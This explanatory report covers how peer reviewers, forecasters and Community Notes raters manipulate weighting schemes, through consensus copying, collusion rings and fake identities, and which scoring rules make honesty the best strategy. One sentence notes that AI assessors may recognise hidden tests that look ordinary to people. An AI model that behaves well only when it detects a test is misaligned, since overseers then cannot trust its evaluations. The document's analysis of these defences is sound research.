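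ICML's use of flags gives authors less reason to lie. In the example with scores of 8 and 4, the false ranking moves both papers by two points, so the author's strong paper would attract extra scrutiny as well as the weak one. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory head might favour papers by students about to graduate, and that authors could learn over several years to exploit the system. The 2023 rankings had no consequences, so they couldn't show whether authors would behave this way. ICML 2026 included a randomised experiment on how the length of an author's ranking affects the results, and Su and colleagues expected to report the findings later in the year.

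### Does any major venue weight reviewers by record?

No major conference or journal appears to weight reviewers' scores by the reviewers' past performance. Area chairs can give more attention to a reviewer they trust, but they rely on judgement, not a published formula.

Some organisations keep records of reviewers but use them for purposes other than weighting. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of 30 research funders, in which more than 60% routinely evaluated the quality of every review. Funders used the results to discard poor reviews and to add notes about reviewers for future reference. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues promise free registration to the top 25% of reviewers and warn that those who neglect their duties may have their own papers rejected. A rough record is enough for these uses, because the organiser only has to identify the best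 and worst reviewers, not decide how much more one competent reviewer should count than another.

Penalties have so far affected few people. *Position* (Zhong, 2026) reports that CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because an author had been a highly irresponsible reviewer. Zhong thinks this punishment is too severe for ordinary careless reviewing, and proposes a points system shared by several conferences. For example, reviewers would earn one point for a standard review and three more for being named outstanding. They could exchange 50 points for an extra expert review of a disputed paper of their own, or 100 for free registration, but could not use points to gain more influence over other people's papers.

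## How can assessors manipulate a scheme that rewards them with influence?

Weighting gives assessors a reason to want a good record, but they can get one without judging well. How an organiser should respond depends on why an assessor wants influence. Some want a high weight because it brings status, prizes or further invitations. They don't mind which paper wins, so the organiser can usually deal with them by changing what earns a good score. Others have a stake in the decision. If Ana's former student wrote one of the papers, Ana may be willing to damage her record to get it accepted, and a better scoring rule won't change that. The organiser has to keep such assessors away from the decisions they have a stake in, or limit their influence on those decisions.

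Weighting also makes a dishonest assessor with a good record more dangerous. If Ana adds two points to the student's paper, the panel's score rises by 0.67 under equal weighting, but by 1.2 if Ana has 60% of the weight.

### Copying the expected consensus

When the organiser scores reviewers by their closeness to the other reviewers' average, reviewers do best by guessing that average. Suppose papers average 5, and two reviewers' honest opinions of the same paper have a correlation of 0.36, as at ICLR in 2023. If Ana thinks a paper deserves 8, the others will on average think it deserves 5 + 0.36 × 3 = 6.1, so her best score is 6.1. But if the others reason the same way, they will also move their scores towards 5, which lowers Ana's best score to 5.4. Another round of this reasoning gives 5.1. Eventually everyone reports 5, all the reviewers have perfect records, and their scores contain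 no information about the papers.

Few people would reason that far. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) cites research suggesting that experts with a reputation to protect tend to forecast close to the likely consensus. But it also cites an experiment in which people gave more accurate answers when they expected rewards for matching each other than when they expected rewards for matching a set of model answers. If assessors can't see each other's answers, the truth may be the easiest thing for them to agree on.

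Copying is a bigger danger when assessors can predict the consensus without doing the work. With the weights that Zahorodnii and colleagues tested, a reviewer could get a large weight by giving every abstract the conference's average score. Raters could do something similar on Community Notes, where users of the social network X write notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that a small model could predict a note's helpfulness score fairly well from its wording alone, without using the post or the pages the note linked to.

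One defence that takes little extra work is to hide reviewers' scores from each other until everyone has submitted, then rate reviewers by how well they agree with a held-out group whose own weights don't depend on agreement. If each paper normally gets three reviews, and a tenth of the papers get three more from the held-out group, the conference needs 10% more reviews. But a reviewer with eight papers would typically share only one with the held-out group, so a useful record would take years to build.

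### Gambling for a top place

A contest that rewards only the top few encourages exaggeration, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 forecasters all believe, correctly, that each of five unrelated events has a 70% chance, and only the one with the best Brier score gets extra weight. If they all report 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 5% chance of winning. If one forecaster instead reports 80% for every event, their expected score is slightly worse (0.22 rather than 0.21), but their chance of winning rises to 53%, because they beat all the others whenever at least four of the events happen.

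Longer records reduce the temptation but don't remove it. Over 100 such events, the forecaster who says 80% would still win about 11% of the time, twice a fair share.

The research that Carvalho and colleagues cite fits this pattern. Experts with a reputation to build tended to overstate the chances of outcomes that they expected the consensus to understate. This suggests that newcomers are more likely than established experts to gamble for weights, though it doesn't show how often forecasters do so.

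The organiser can discourage gambling by making weights rise gradually with the score, as shrinkage does. Cooke's optimised cut-off does the opposite, often leaving only one or two experts with any weight. However, gradual weights give the best assessors less extra influence and remove a prize that may motivate people, such as the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster title. Even with gradual weights, honesty may not be exactly the best strategy, depending on the formula that turns scores into weights.

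Assessors with a stake in the decision exaggerate for a different reason, which is to move the combined score. If Ana gives a paper 10 instead of 8 while Ben and Carl give it 4 and 3, the average rises from 5 to 5.7. The median stays at 4, so using it would remove Ana's reason to exaggerate here. But the median also stays at 4 when Ana alone has noticed how good the paper is. And if Ana has more than half the weight, a weighted median offers no protection, because it always equals Ana's score.

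### Taking care only on tests

Suppose an assessor answers 100 yes-or-no questions, ten of which are known-answer questions that look slightly different from the rest. The assessor works carefully on those ten, gets nine right, and guesses on the other 90. The organiser measures an accuracy of 90% and assigns a log-odds weight of 2.20, although the assessor's answers to the other 90 should get a weight of zero.

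An assessor can also work carefully until the organiser has set the weights, and then stop. Carvalho and colleagues raise this objection to a 2001 proposal for peer review. Reviewers would first assess short texts for which experts had written model reviews, and their results would determine the weight of their later reviews. Once the model reviews run out, the scheme gives reviewers no reason to stay honest.

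Reviewers sometimes break rules when reviewing ordinary papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using AI. We don't know whether these reviewers would have behaved better if they had recognised that they were being tested. But the case shows that a conference can't assume reviewers will follow its rules, even when their own papers are at risk.

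The usual defence is unannounced tests that look like ordinary items and continue after assessors have earned their weights. Centaur Labs did this with its skin-lesion app. An assessor who guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 3% chance of getting all five of five hidden tests right.

However, hidden tests use up assessors' time. If one item in ten is a test, an assessor has to judge about 50 items to encounter five tests. An app user can do that in an afternoon, but a reviewer who reads eight papers a year would need about six years. A fake paper would also waste hours of each reviewer's time. AI assessors may also recognise tests that look ordinary to people.

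Unannounced tests work against laziness, but not against someone who judges nearly everything honestly and lies only about the item that matters.

### Saving up a good record for one decision

An assessor who answers 95 of 100 minor questions correctly gets a log-odds weight of 2.94, enough to outvote three colleagues with accuracies of 0.7, whose combined weight is 2.54. If the assessor then lies about an important question and the organiser later discovers the answer was wrong, the weight falls only to 2.76, because the important question counts as just one of 101.

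Community Notes shows how such a scheme might work at scale. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Its main algorithm adjusts for each rater's estimated leniency and general viewpoint, then gives raters equal influence on the note's score. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings more closely matched the notes' estimated quality. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On busy notes, the weighted version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the unweighted version's accuracy, although the researchers had to judge each version against its own later estimates.

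Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a reputation by rating many notes honestly and then exploit it on a few. One of their simulations comes close to testing this. They grouped real raters who had at least 50 past ratings and had every member of a group give the lowest rating to the same good notes. When groups of ten attacked ten notes each, weighting reduced the damage (the average squared change in the notes' scores) by only 8% compared with equal influence. When groups of 40 attacked 40 notes each, it reduced the damage by 39%. The likely reason is that ten dishonest ratings barely affect a long honest record, while 40 affect it more. An attacker with a good record who rated only one note dishonestly would therefore probably lose almost no weight.

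On Community Notes, a rating history can help a manipulator even if it earns no extra weight. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on the system at X, studied an attack in which accounts build rating histories that suggest different viewpoints, then all support the same note. They estimate that fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for publication. It would cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans. These estimates are calculated from past data and cover X's main algorithm without its other safeguards, so real attacks should be harder.

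The simplest defence is to cap everyone's weight, but this also limits honest experts. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a cap of 40% would allow the two weaker assessors to outvote the best one, which would lower the panel's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

A defence against one kind of attack can make another easier. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes a second route to publication on Community Notes, which caps the influence of each rating and accepts a note only if it would still qualify after one more hostile rating. In tests on X's data, adding this route reduced the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But the share that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. The second route can publish good notes that the first would have missed, but attackers can also use it to get notes published.

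Organisers can also give recent judgements more weight, which Goyal and colleagues suggest as future work. Assessors would then have to keep judging well to keep their influence. But estimates of their skill would be noisier, because they would effectively rely on fewer judgements.

A more direct remedy for assessors with a stake in the decision is to stop them from choosing what they judge. X now asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, and doesn't show a note as helpful if the score from their ratings differs too much from the score from all ratings. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. But the sample has to be large enough to give a reliable score, or X will hold back good notes by mistake.

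### Starting again under a new name

A bad record does not deter an assessor who can abandon it. In Goyal and colleagues' system, the least reliable 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence, while new accounts started close to normal. One of these raters could therefore double their influence by opening a new account. X requires a verified phone number, which Selvam and colleagues price at about $3 a month.

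Slow entry makes this less attractive, because newcomers start with little or no weight and have to earn more. Goyal and colleagues expect that starting raters at zero would make manipulation harder but delay reliable scores for new notes. Much of the burden falls on honest newcomers. If full weight required 20 checked judgements, someone who reviewed eight papers a year would wait two and a half years for it.

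Slow entry also fails if people can use someone else's record. In 2024 and 2025, staff at OpenReview, a platform used by most major AI conferences, found 94 fake profiles (Shah, Bok and colleagues, *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, 2025). Researchers had registered as reviewers with another person's name, employer and publications, then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. Some created several profiles to improve their chances. They wanted particular papers accepted, but an assessor with a bad record could use the same method to escape it.

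Checking email addresses did little to stop them. All 94 profiles had working addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities, often because universities let members create extra addresses in any name. NeurIPS (2026) warns that new profiles without an institutional address may wait up to two weeks for approval, but those with one become active automatically, so that check alone would have let most of the 94 through.

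Shah and colleagues recommend checking that reviewers control the accounts they used to submit earlier papers, and asking established researchers to vouch for people without such a history. This would make impersonation harder but would also exclude some competent newcomers who have no one to vouch for them.

### Collusion and mutual rating

If assessors rate each other's work, friends can raise each other's weights. Suppose three strangers each rate Ana's reviews 4 out of 7 and two friends each rate them 7. The average is 5.2, but the median is still 4. An organiser can therefore protect the ratings by choosing raters at random and using the median. More people then have to rate each review, because a median needs roughly 50% more ratings to be as precise as an average.

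Reviewers who collude at conferences are usually trying to get papers accepted, not to increase the weight given to their own judgements. Many large conferences let reviewers *bid*, or say which papers they would like to review, and their software takes the bids into account when it assigns papers. In a *collusion ring*, reviewers arrange to be assigned each other's papers and then review them favourably.

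The best-known allegations concern computer architecture. According to *JIC Public Announcement Feb 8 2021* (2021), from the professional computing society ACM, an anonymous blogger posted confidential submission details, reviewers' comments and authors' names from the field's ISCA conference in 2019. This was the first verifiable evidence that someone had breached the confidential reviewing process, and ACM opened an extensive investigation. ACM's computer architecture group, SIGARCH, also reported allegations from other conferences that people had asked reviewers to support papers under review.

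AI conferences have similar problems. NeurIPS says a few reviewers have bid deceptively in past years, and it now threatens colluders with rejection of all their papers and a report to their employers. Anonymity offers only limited protection. ICLR (2025) reported that people had exploited a software bug to get the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total. It also said that it immediately heard of possible attempts at collusion.

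Colluders no longer need to know each other. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found public posts in which reviewers invited strangers to exchange bids and high scores. Such deals can hold because authors always see the reviews of their own papers. Suppose two strangers, Gita and Hugo, promise to praise each other's papers. If they deal with each other only once, both have a reason to break the promise, since writing the praise takes effort and risks a penalty, while the fate of each one's own paper depends on what the other writes. But Hugo will find out if Gita cheats, and can warn the group before the next conference deadline.

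Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers to estimate what colluders gain. A simple collusive bid raised a reviewer's chance of being assigned their partner's paper from 0.3% to 31%. Collusion between two people raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, so the organisers would not have noticed from overall results. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, because conferences don't release their bidding data.

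Conferences can make collusion harder by assigning papers partly at random, which lowers the chance that a colluder gets the partner's paper. Xing and Brian point out that randomness also makes promises harder to enforce, since Hugo can't tell whether Gita failed to bid or was unlucky in the draw. However, some papers then go to less suitable reviewers. Xing and Brian cite an estimate that random assignment lowers the quality of matches by 5% to 15%.

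*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) suggests an easier measure, which is to require every reviewer to bid on at least 20 papers, more than a ring is likely to have. But reviewers then have to bid on some papers that don't interest them, which makes the bids less useful for matching reviewers to papers. Having several reviewers per paper also helps. Berger and Kozyrakis, who chaired the programme committee of the ASPLOS conference in 2021, concede that one friendly reviewer could still get a borderline paper accepted, but they consider it much harder to place the two or three needed to rescue a weak paper.

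A large enough group can also corrupt the records if the organiser scores assessors by agreement. X ignores raters whose ratings match the final verdict on a note less than two thirds of the time. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. The filter worked well while these raters made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, even without coordinating, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes. Raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress all of that side's notes. Even without saboteurs, the algorithm left 30% to 40% of the simulated helpful notes unpublished, so the exact thresholds may not apply to X. Scoring raters against known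 answers or a held-out group would prevent saboteurs from shifting the standard, but somebody has to supply those answers or recruit that group.

Colluders are hard to catch afterwards. Xing and Brian tested several detectors on simulated data in which 5% of 9,000 reviewers colluded, and set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers. At that rate, even a detector that caught all 450 colluders would also flag about 428 honest reviewers, and the detectors they tested missed many colluders. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) warns that false accusations can damage reputations and lead to unfair rejections. Researchers in small fields are especially at risk because they have honest reasons to bid on each other's papers. For this reason, *CABAL* (2026), another simulation of collusive bidding, recommends acting before or during assignment,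 for example by limiting how much bids count, instead of relying only on looking for suspicious reviews afterwards.

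## Which weighting rules make honesty the best strategy?

For questions whose outcomes become known, some weighting rules ensure that assessors who want influence for its own sake can never raise their expected weight by reporting falsely. These rules reduce accuracy only slightly. The known rules give weaker protection against false reports when outcomes never become known, or when an assessor wants a particular result.

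### Multiplicative weights

Most of this research starts from *multiplicative weights*, a standard method for combining forecasts on a stream of questions. Every assessor begins with a weight of 1. After each question, the organiser computes each assessor's loss, which is a score between 0 and 1 such as the Brier score, and multiplies their weight by

1 − η × loss

where η (eta), the *learning rate*, sets how fast the weights change. Dividing each weight by the total gives the assessors' shares. The organiser can average the forecasts using these shares, or follow one assessor chosen at random, with chances equal to the shares.

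Small differences in skill soon produce large differences in weight. With η = 0.3, after 20 questions, an assessor who scores 0.1 on every question has 3.6 times the weight of one who scores 0.3 on every question. After 100 questions, the ratio is almost 600.

If the organiser follows one of K assessors at random, the method guarantees an expected total loss of at most 1 + η times the best assessor's total, plus ln(K)/η. This holds even if the assessors' errors are related or their skill changes. For example, with ten assessors, an η of 0.1, and a best assessor whose losses add up to 200 over 1,000 questions, the organiser's expected total is at most 1.1 × 200 + 23 = 243. If η is set smaller for longer series of questions, the organiser's expected excess loss over the best assessor, called regret, grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. The average regret per question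 therefore falls towards zero, which is why researchers call such a method *no-regret*.

However, this guarantee is relative to the best assessor's reports, which may differ from that assessor's beliefs. If the best-informed assessors misreport, the organiser can have low regret and still forecast badly.

### Assessors who want a high weight

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studied assessors who choose their reports to maximise their expected weight. If the organiser measures loss by absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, an assessor who believes an event is 49% likely will report 0%. This lowers their expected loss only from 0.4998 to 0.49, but it can badly mislead the organiser. Suppose the only other assessor is certain that the event will happen. Their honest reports would average 74.5%, which clearly favours "yes", but the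 organiser receives reports of 0% and 100%, which average 50% and favour neither outcome.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty maximises an assessor's expected weight exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is a proper scoring rule, so multiplicative weights based on it make honesty the best strategy for assessors who care only about their own weight.

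They also prove that honesty maximises a colluding group's total expected weight, but their proof evaluates each member's weight using that member's own belief. Colluders who share their beliefs with each other can do better. If one thinks an event is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 50% likely, they can both report 70%. The sum of their Brier scores then falls from 0.26 to 0.18 if the event happens, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it doesn't. This does little harm if the two have similar weights, because the combined forecast hardly changes, but it hides which of them knew more.

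Some organisers care about absolute error. When Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote, the American forecasting website FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by this measure. Such an organiser could set the weights with a proper scoring rule and still judge the combined forecast by absolute error, but the two measures can rank assessors differently. For example, someone who always says 50% has an average absolute error of 0.5, the same as someone who always says 0 or 100% and is right half the time. The first person has a much better Brier score (0.25 compared with 0.5), so they can keep a large weight that their absolute error doesn't justify.

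Because of this conflict, no multiplicative algorithm that meets some mild technical conditions brings average regret under absolute error to zero in the worst case, whether or not it rewards honesty. The best incentive-compatible rule that Roughgarden and Schrijvers found keeps the organiser's long-run loss within 2.62 times the best assessor's. With honest assessors, that ratio could approach 1.

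Ordinary cases look much better than this worst case. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten assessors who alternated between well-informed and badly informed periods. After 10,000 questions, the total loss under incentive-compatible rules was about 2% higher than the best assessor's. Under the standard rule, everyone exaggerated, and the loss was 15% to 20% higher than the best assessor's. The incentive-compatible rules all did about equally well, so honest reports seem to matter more than the choice of proper scoring rule.

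### Assessors who want a large share

An assessor's influence depends on their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would change nothing. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that squared error is no longer enough to make honesty the best strategy once assessors care about their share.

Suppose three assessors each start with a weight of 1, η is 0.5, and two of them report 0%. The third believes the event is 50% likely. If the third reports 50%, their weight becomes 0.875 whatever happens. The other two keep their weights if the event doesn't happen and drop to 0.5 each if it does. The third assessor's share of the total weight is therefore 0.875/2.875 = 0.304 if the event doesn't happen and 0.875/1.875 = 0.467 if it does, an average of 0.3855. Reporting 53% raises the average to 0.3857.

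An assessor gains by exaggerating here because the total weight is smaller when the event happens, so each bit of extra weight adds more to the assessor's share in that case. The assessor loses some weight if the event doesn't happen, but that weight would have added less to their share. The gain is tiny, and it would be hard to find without knowing what the others will report.

The distinction also matters for *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which proposes weights for people whose feedback helps to train language models. Its argument for honesty is that a false report lowers a worker's expected weight. If workers care about their share, that argument does not rule out small exaggerations like the one above.

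### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues found a solution in *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on the quality of their own forecasts and the organiser redistributes the money. In one such mechanism, each person gets back

bet × (1 − own loss + average loss)

where larger bets count for more in the average. People who forecast better than average gain what the others lose, so the total stays the same.

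The new rule treats shares of influence as the money. Betting a whole share would be too risky, because an assessor with a 10% share who was completely wrong while everyone else was exactly right would drop to 1% after a single question. Assessors therefore bet only a fraction η of their share and keep the rest:

new share = (1 − η) × old share + η × old share × (1 − own loss + average loss)

This simplifies to the *Weighted-Score Update*:

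new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

Suppose three assessors with equal shares report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the event happens, and η is 0.3. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.27.

| Report | Own loss minus average | Multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.26 | 1.078 | 0.359 |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | 1.033 | 0.344 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.889 | 0.296 |

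Multiplicative weights would have given almost the same shares: 0.362, 0.345 and 0.293. But that method divides by a total that depends on the outcome and on everyone's reports, while the new shares already add up to 1 (apart from rounding in the table).

Honesty is best because an assessor's report affects their new share only through their own loss. That loss appears twice in the formula, once directly and once as part of the average. If the assessor's old share is s, the two together change the new share by −η × s × (1 − s) × own loss. The assessor therefore maximises their expected share by minimising their expected loss, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting their true belief. In the earlier example with two assessors reporting 0, the third would now expect a share of 0.3611 from reporting 50% and 0.3610 from reporting 53%.

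Freeman and colleagues prove that, with T questions, K assessors and η set to √(ln(K)/T), regret is at most 2√(T ln K). For ten assessors and 1,000 questions, this bound is 96, or 0.096 per question. That is a weak guarantee, because always answering 50% gives a Brier score of only 0.25. With 100,000 questions, the bound falls below 0.01 per question.

The rule did better than this in practice. Freeman and colleagues used forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight competition on American football. In the 2018–19 season, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast all 267 games. The researchers drew groups from these 302 and ran each rule on their forecasts. The Weighted-Score Update had nearly the same regret as multiplicative weights, and the next season's results were similar.

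Both rules did worse than *Hedge*, a variant that multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss). For squared error, Hedge can keep total regret below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of questions, but it isn't exactly incentive-compatible. The test also used the same forecasts for every rule, and people had made them for a different contest. It therefore shows that the Weighted-Score Update loses little accuracy compared with multiplicative weights, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy improves when assessors respond to the rule by being more honest.

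Consulting every assessor on every question can be expensive. Freeman and colleagues also give a version for an organiser who consults only one assessor per question, but its regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, changed how that version estimates losses and brought the growth back to roughly √T. Going from 1,000 questions to a million cuts average regret by a factor of about 10 with the older version and about 30 with the newer one.

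### Assessors who plan ahead

The proof for the Weighted-Score Update covers assessors who care about their share on the next question. Someone who cares about later questions can sometimes benefit from misreporting. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two assessors and two questions. The first assessor believes the events are 70% and 60% likely, while the second reports 40% and 0%. The first assessor therefore sees the second question as a chance to gain a lot of influence. The gain is greatest when the two shares are equal, so the first assessor does better by keeping their share steady until then. With η = 0.3, their best report on the first question is about 69.8% instead of 70%, which raises their expected final share by less than one millionth.

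An organiser could reasonably ignore such a small incentive, though Freeman and colleagues don't know whether other cases produce larger ones. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove that under a family of standard methods that includes Hedge, an assessor never benefits from reporting anything far from their belief, however they value influence in different future rounds. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), the scope for misreporting under Hedge shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, so it is a tenth as large with 100 times as many questions. An organiser with many questions can therefore get both low regret and nearly honest reports from a standard method with a low learning rate.

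Contests with a single winner create much stronger incentives to misreport. Frongillo and colleagues describe three forecasters of an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, admitted to skewing their predictions.

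An organiser can remove this incentive by holding a lottery on each event. In a method called ELF, each forecaster's chance of winning a point rises with the accuracy of their forecast, and the forecaster with the most points wins the contest. Taking risks doesn't help, because forecasters do best by maximising their chance of winning each point. But the lotteries add a lot of luck. With 100 forecasters, the formula Frongillo and colleagues prove requires about 440,000 events to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest anyway, picking the top scorer would give the same assurance after about 1,500 events.

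*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) adapts the lottery into the first no-regret rule that makes exact honesty the best strategy for assessors who plan ahead. For each past question, the organiser picks one assessor at random and gives them a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × loss. The organiser then follows the assessor with the fewest penalty points, and redraws all the lotteries before the next question.

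This rule is also slow to identify better assessors. Suppose two of ten assessors have average Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.25, a big difference in skill. After 1,000 questions they can expect about 54 and 56 penalty points, but chance easily outweighs a two-point gap, so the better assessor would have fewer points only about 59% of the time. Comparing their Brier scores directly would almost certainly identify the better assessor.

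The proof also assumes that assessors see the questions as unrelated, but several races in the same election are related. Freeman and colleagues expect their simpler rule to be a better choice in practice than a lottery, even for assessors who plan ahead. This seems right, given how little such assessors gained in the example.

### Rewarding honesty without outcomes

Peer reviewers can't be scored against outcomes, and scoring them by closeness to the consensus tempts them to hide unusual opinions. *Peer prediction*, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, also compares reviewers with one another but doesn't simply reward agreement. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, the organiser uses one reviewer's report to calculate how likely a second reviewer is to give each verdict, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the second reviewer's actual verdict.

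Suppose one paper in ten is good, and reviewers like 80% of the good papers and 10% of the others. If Ana likes a paper, there is a 43% chance that Ben does too. If she dislikes it, the chance is 12%. Ben will probably dislike the paper either way, so a reward for agreement would tempt Ana to always say "poor". Under peer prediction, the organiser instead converts Ana's report into a forecast that Ben will like the paper, 43% if she says "good" and 12% if she says "poor", and scores that forecast against Ben's report. If Ana likes the paper, the expected Brier score is 0.245 for the 43% forecast and 0.343 for the 12% forecast. Lower scores are better, so Ana does best by being honest if Ben is honest.

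The organiser needs past reviews to calculate these chances, and a new conference has none. The *Bayesian truth serum*, another method that Carvalho and colleagues describe, instead asks assessors for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If assessors predict that 10% will say "reject" and 15% do, everyone who said "reject" gets ln(15/10) = 0.41 for their answer, and everyone who said "accept" gets ln(85/90) = −0.06. This encourages honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Someone who holds an unusual view therefore expects it to be more common than others predict.

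But the truth serum's guarantee assumes an infinite number of people, as Lu and Kong (2023) note in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*. A later version needs at least six people, provided that they all use the same strategy. Most conference papers get only three or four reviews.

A more serious problem with peer prediction is that honesty is the best strategy only if the other reviewers are honest. Suppose all the reviewers in the example call every paper poor without reading it. The organiser then scores each of them on a 12% forecast of something that never happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.014. Honest reviewers would get a worse average score, 0.127, because their opinions differ. Nobody gains by being the only honest reviewer. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*.

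In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggested fixing this by rewarding reviewers for how often they agree on the same paper, minus how often their verdicts match on different papers. Reviewers who always say "poor" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. The honest reviewers in the example agree on 81% of shared papers and 72% of different ones, so they earn 0.09.

Reviewers can still beat this rule by coordinating on something easy to see, such as the length of a paper's proof, which is Lu and Kong's example of a "cheap signal". If half of the papers contain a long proof and reviewers approve exactly those without judging the arguments, two reviewers' verdicts always match on the same paper and match half the time on different papers. They earn 0.5, more than five times as much as the honest reviewers.

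*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that organisers should rely on *spot checks* instead, comparing a sample of reports with a trusted answer. Plain spot checks don't reward reviewers for matching their colleagues, so reviewers gain nothing by coordinating. The paper proves that, under fairly natural conditions, plain spot checks require no more checking than combining them with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that if careful work takes reviewers no effort, any amount of spot-checking is enough to make them honest, so the comparison is bound to favour plain checks. It accepts, however, that low-effort signals may be a very strong argument against peer prediction.

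Evidence from actual use is more encouraging. In experiments by Carvalho and colleagues, reviewers wrote more accurate reviews when their reward depended on comparisons with other reviewers than when they had no incentive. But the theory behind the method assumes that reviewers start with the same expectations, can't talk to each other and have no other interests. These assumptions are reasonable for a short experiment, but less so for a small research field.

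Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a language model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. An answer that raises the predicted probability of the third model's answer from 20% to 40% earns ln(40/20) = 0.69, and one that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. However, a wrong answer could also earn a high score if the models share a mistake, because one model's mistake then helps predict another's.

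### Raters with an outside stake

All the rules so far assume that assessors want only influence or a good score, but some have other motives. Weather forecasters, for example, sometimes announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, because viewers dislike being surprised by rain. These rules also do not protect against fake identities, so someone who joins a pool under five names starts with five shares.

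Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a way to limit the damage raters can do, whatever their motives. Its *influence limiter* is for websites that use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like, where sellers may pay for good ratings. Each rating moves the prediction for an item. When the user later rates the item, earlier raters gain credit if they moved the prediction closer to the user's rating and lose credit if they moved it further away. Raters can never move a prediction so far that they could lose more credit than they have.

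New raters start with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the organiser wants to withstand and c is the total damage the organiser will tolerate. Suppose c is 1, n is 100 and the system measures damage in squared error. A newcomer has a credit of 0.01 and can move a prediction of 50% only to about 51%. If the user likes the item, the newcomer's credit roughly doubles. A rater who is right about eight items in a row, each predicted at 50%, can then move a prediction to 100%.

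Because credit grows this quickly, the system can withstand more fake identities with little loss to honest raters. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 makes the starting credit a hundred times smaller, but a rater then needs about 15 correct ratings to reach full influence, instead of eight. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c.

They also prove that no useful system can withstand an attacker who can create unlimited identities. If an attacker opens 1,024 accounts that guess at random between "like" and "dislike", about one will be right ten times in a row. The organiser can't distinguish that account from an expert's without a longer record, and an attacker with enough accounts can produce lucky records of any length.

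The influence limiter makes raters earn influence before they use it, so their total damage can't exceed the good they have done by more than their starting credit. Raters can still build up a good record and exploit it on one decision. Because the limiter counts errors of the same size equally on every item, ruining one important prediction can do more harm than the good done by improving many unimportant ones. The limit also covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker might rate an item to distort how the system interprets later ratings.

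The table compares these rules by the manipulations they prevent.

| Rule | Manipulation it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights with absolute error | None of those above | Reporting 0 or 100% whatever one believes |
| Multiplicative weights with squared error | Exaggerating to raise one's own weight | Slight exaggeration to raise one's share |
| Weighted-Score Update | Exaggerating to raise one's share on the next question | Tiny gains from planning ahead; fake identities; lying for an outside reward |
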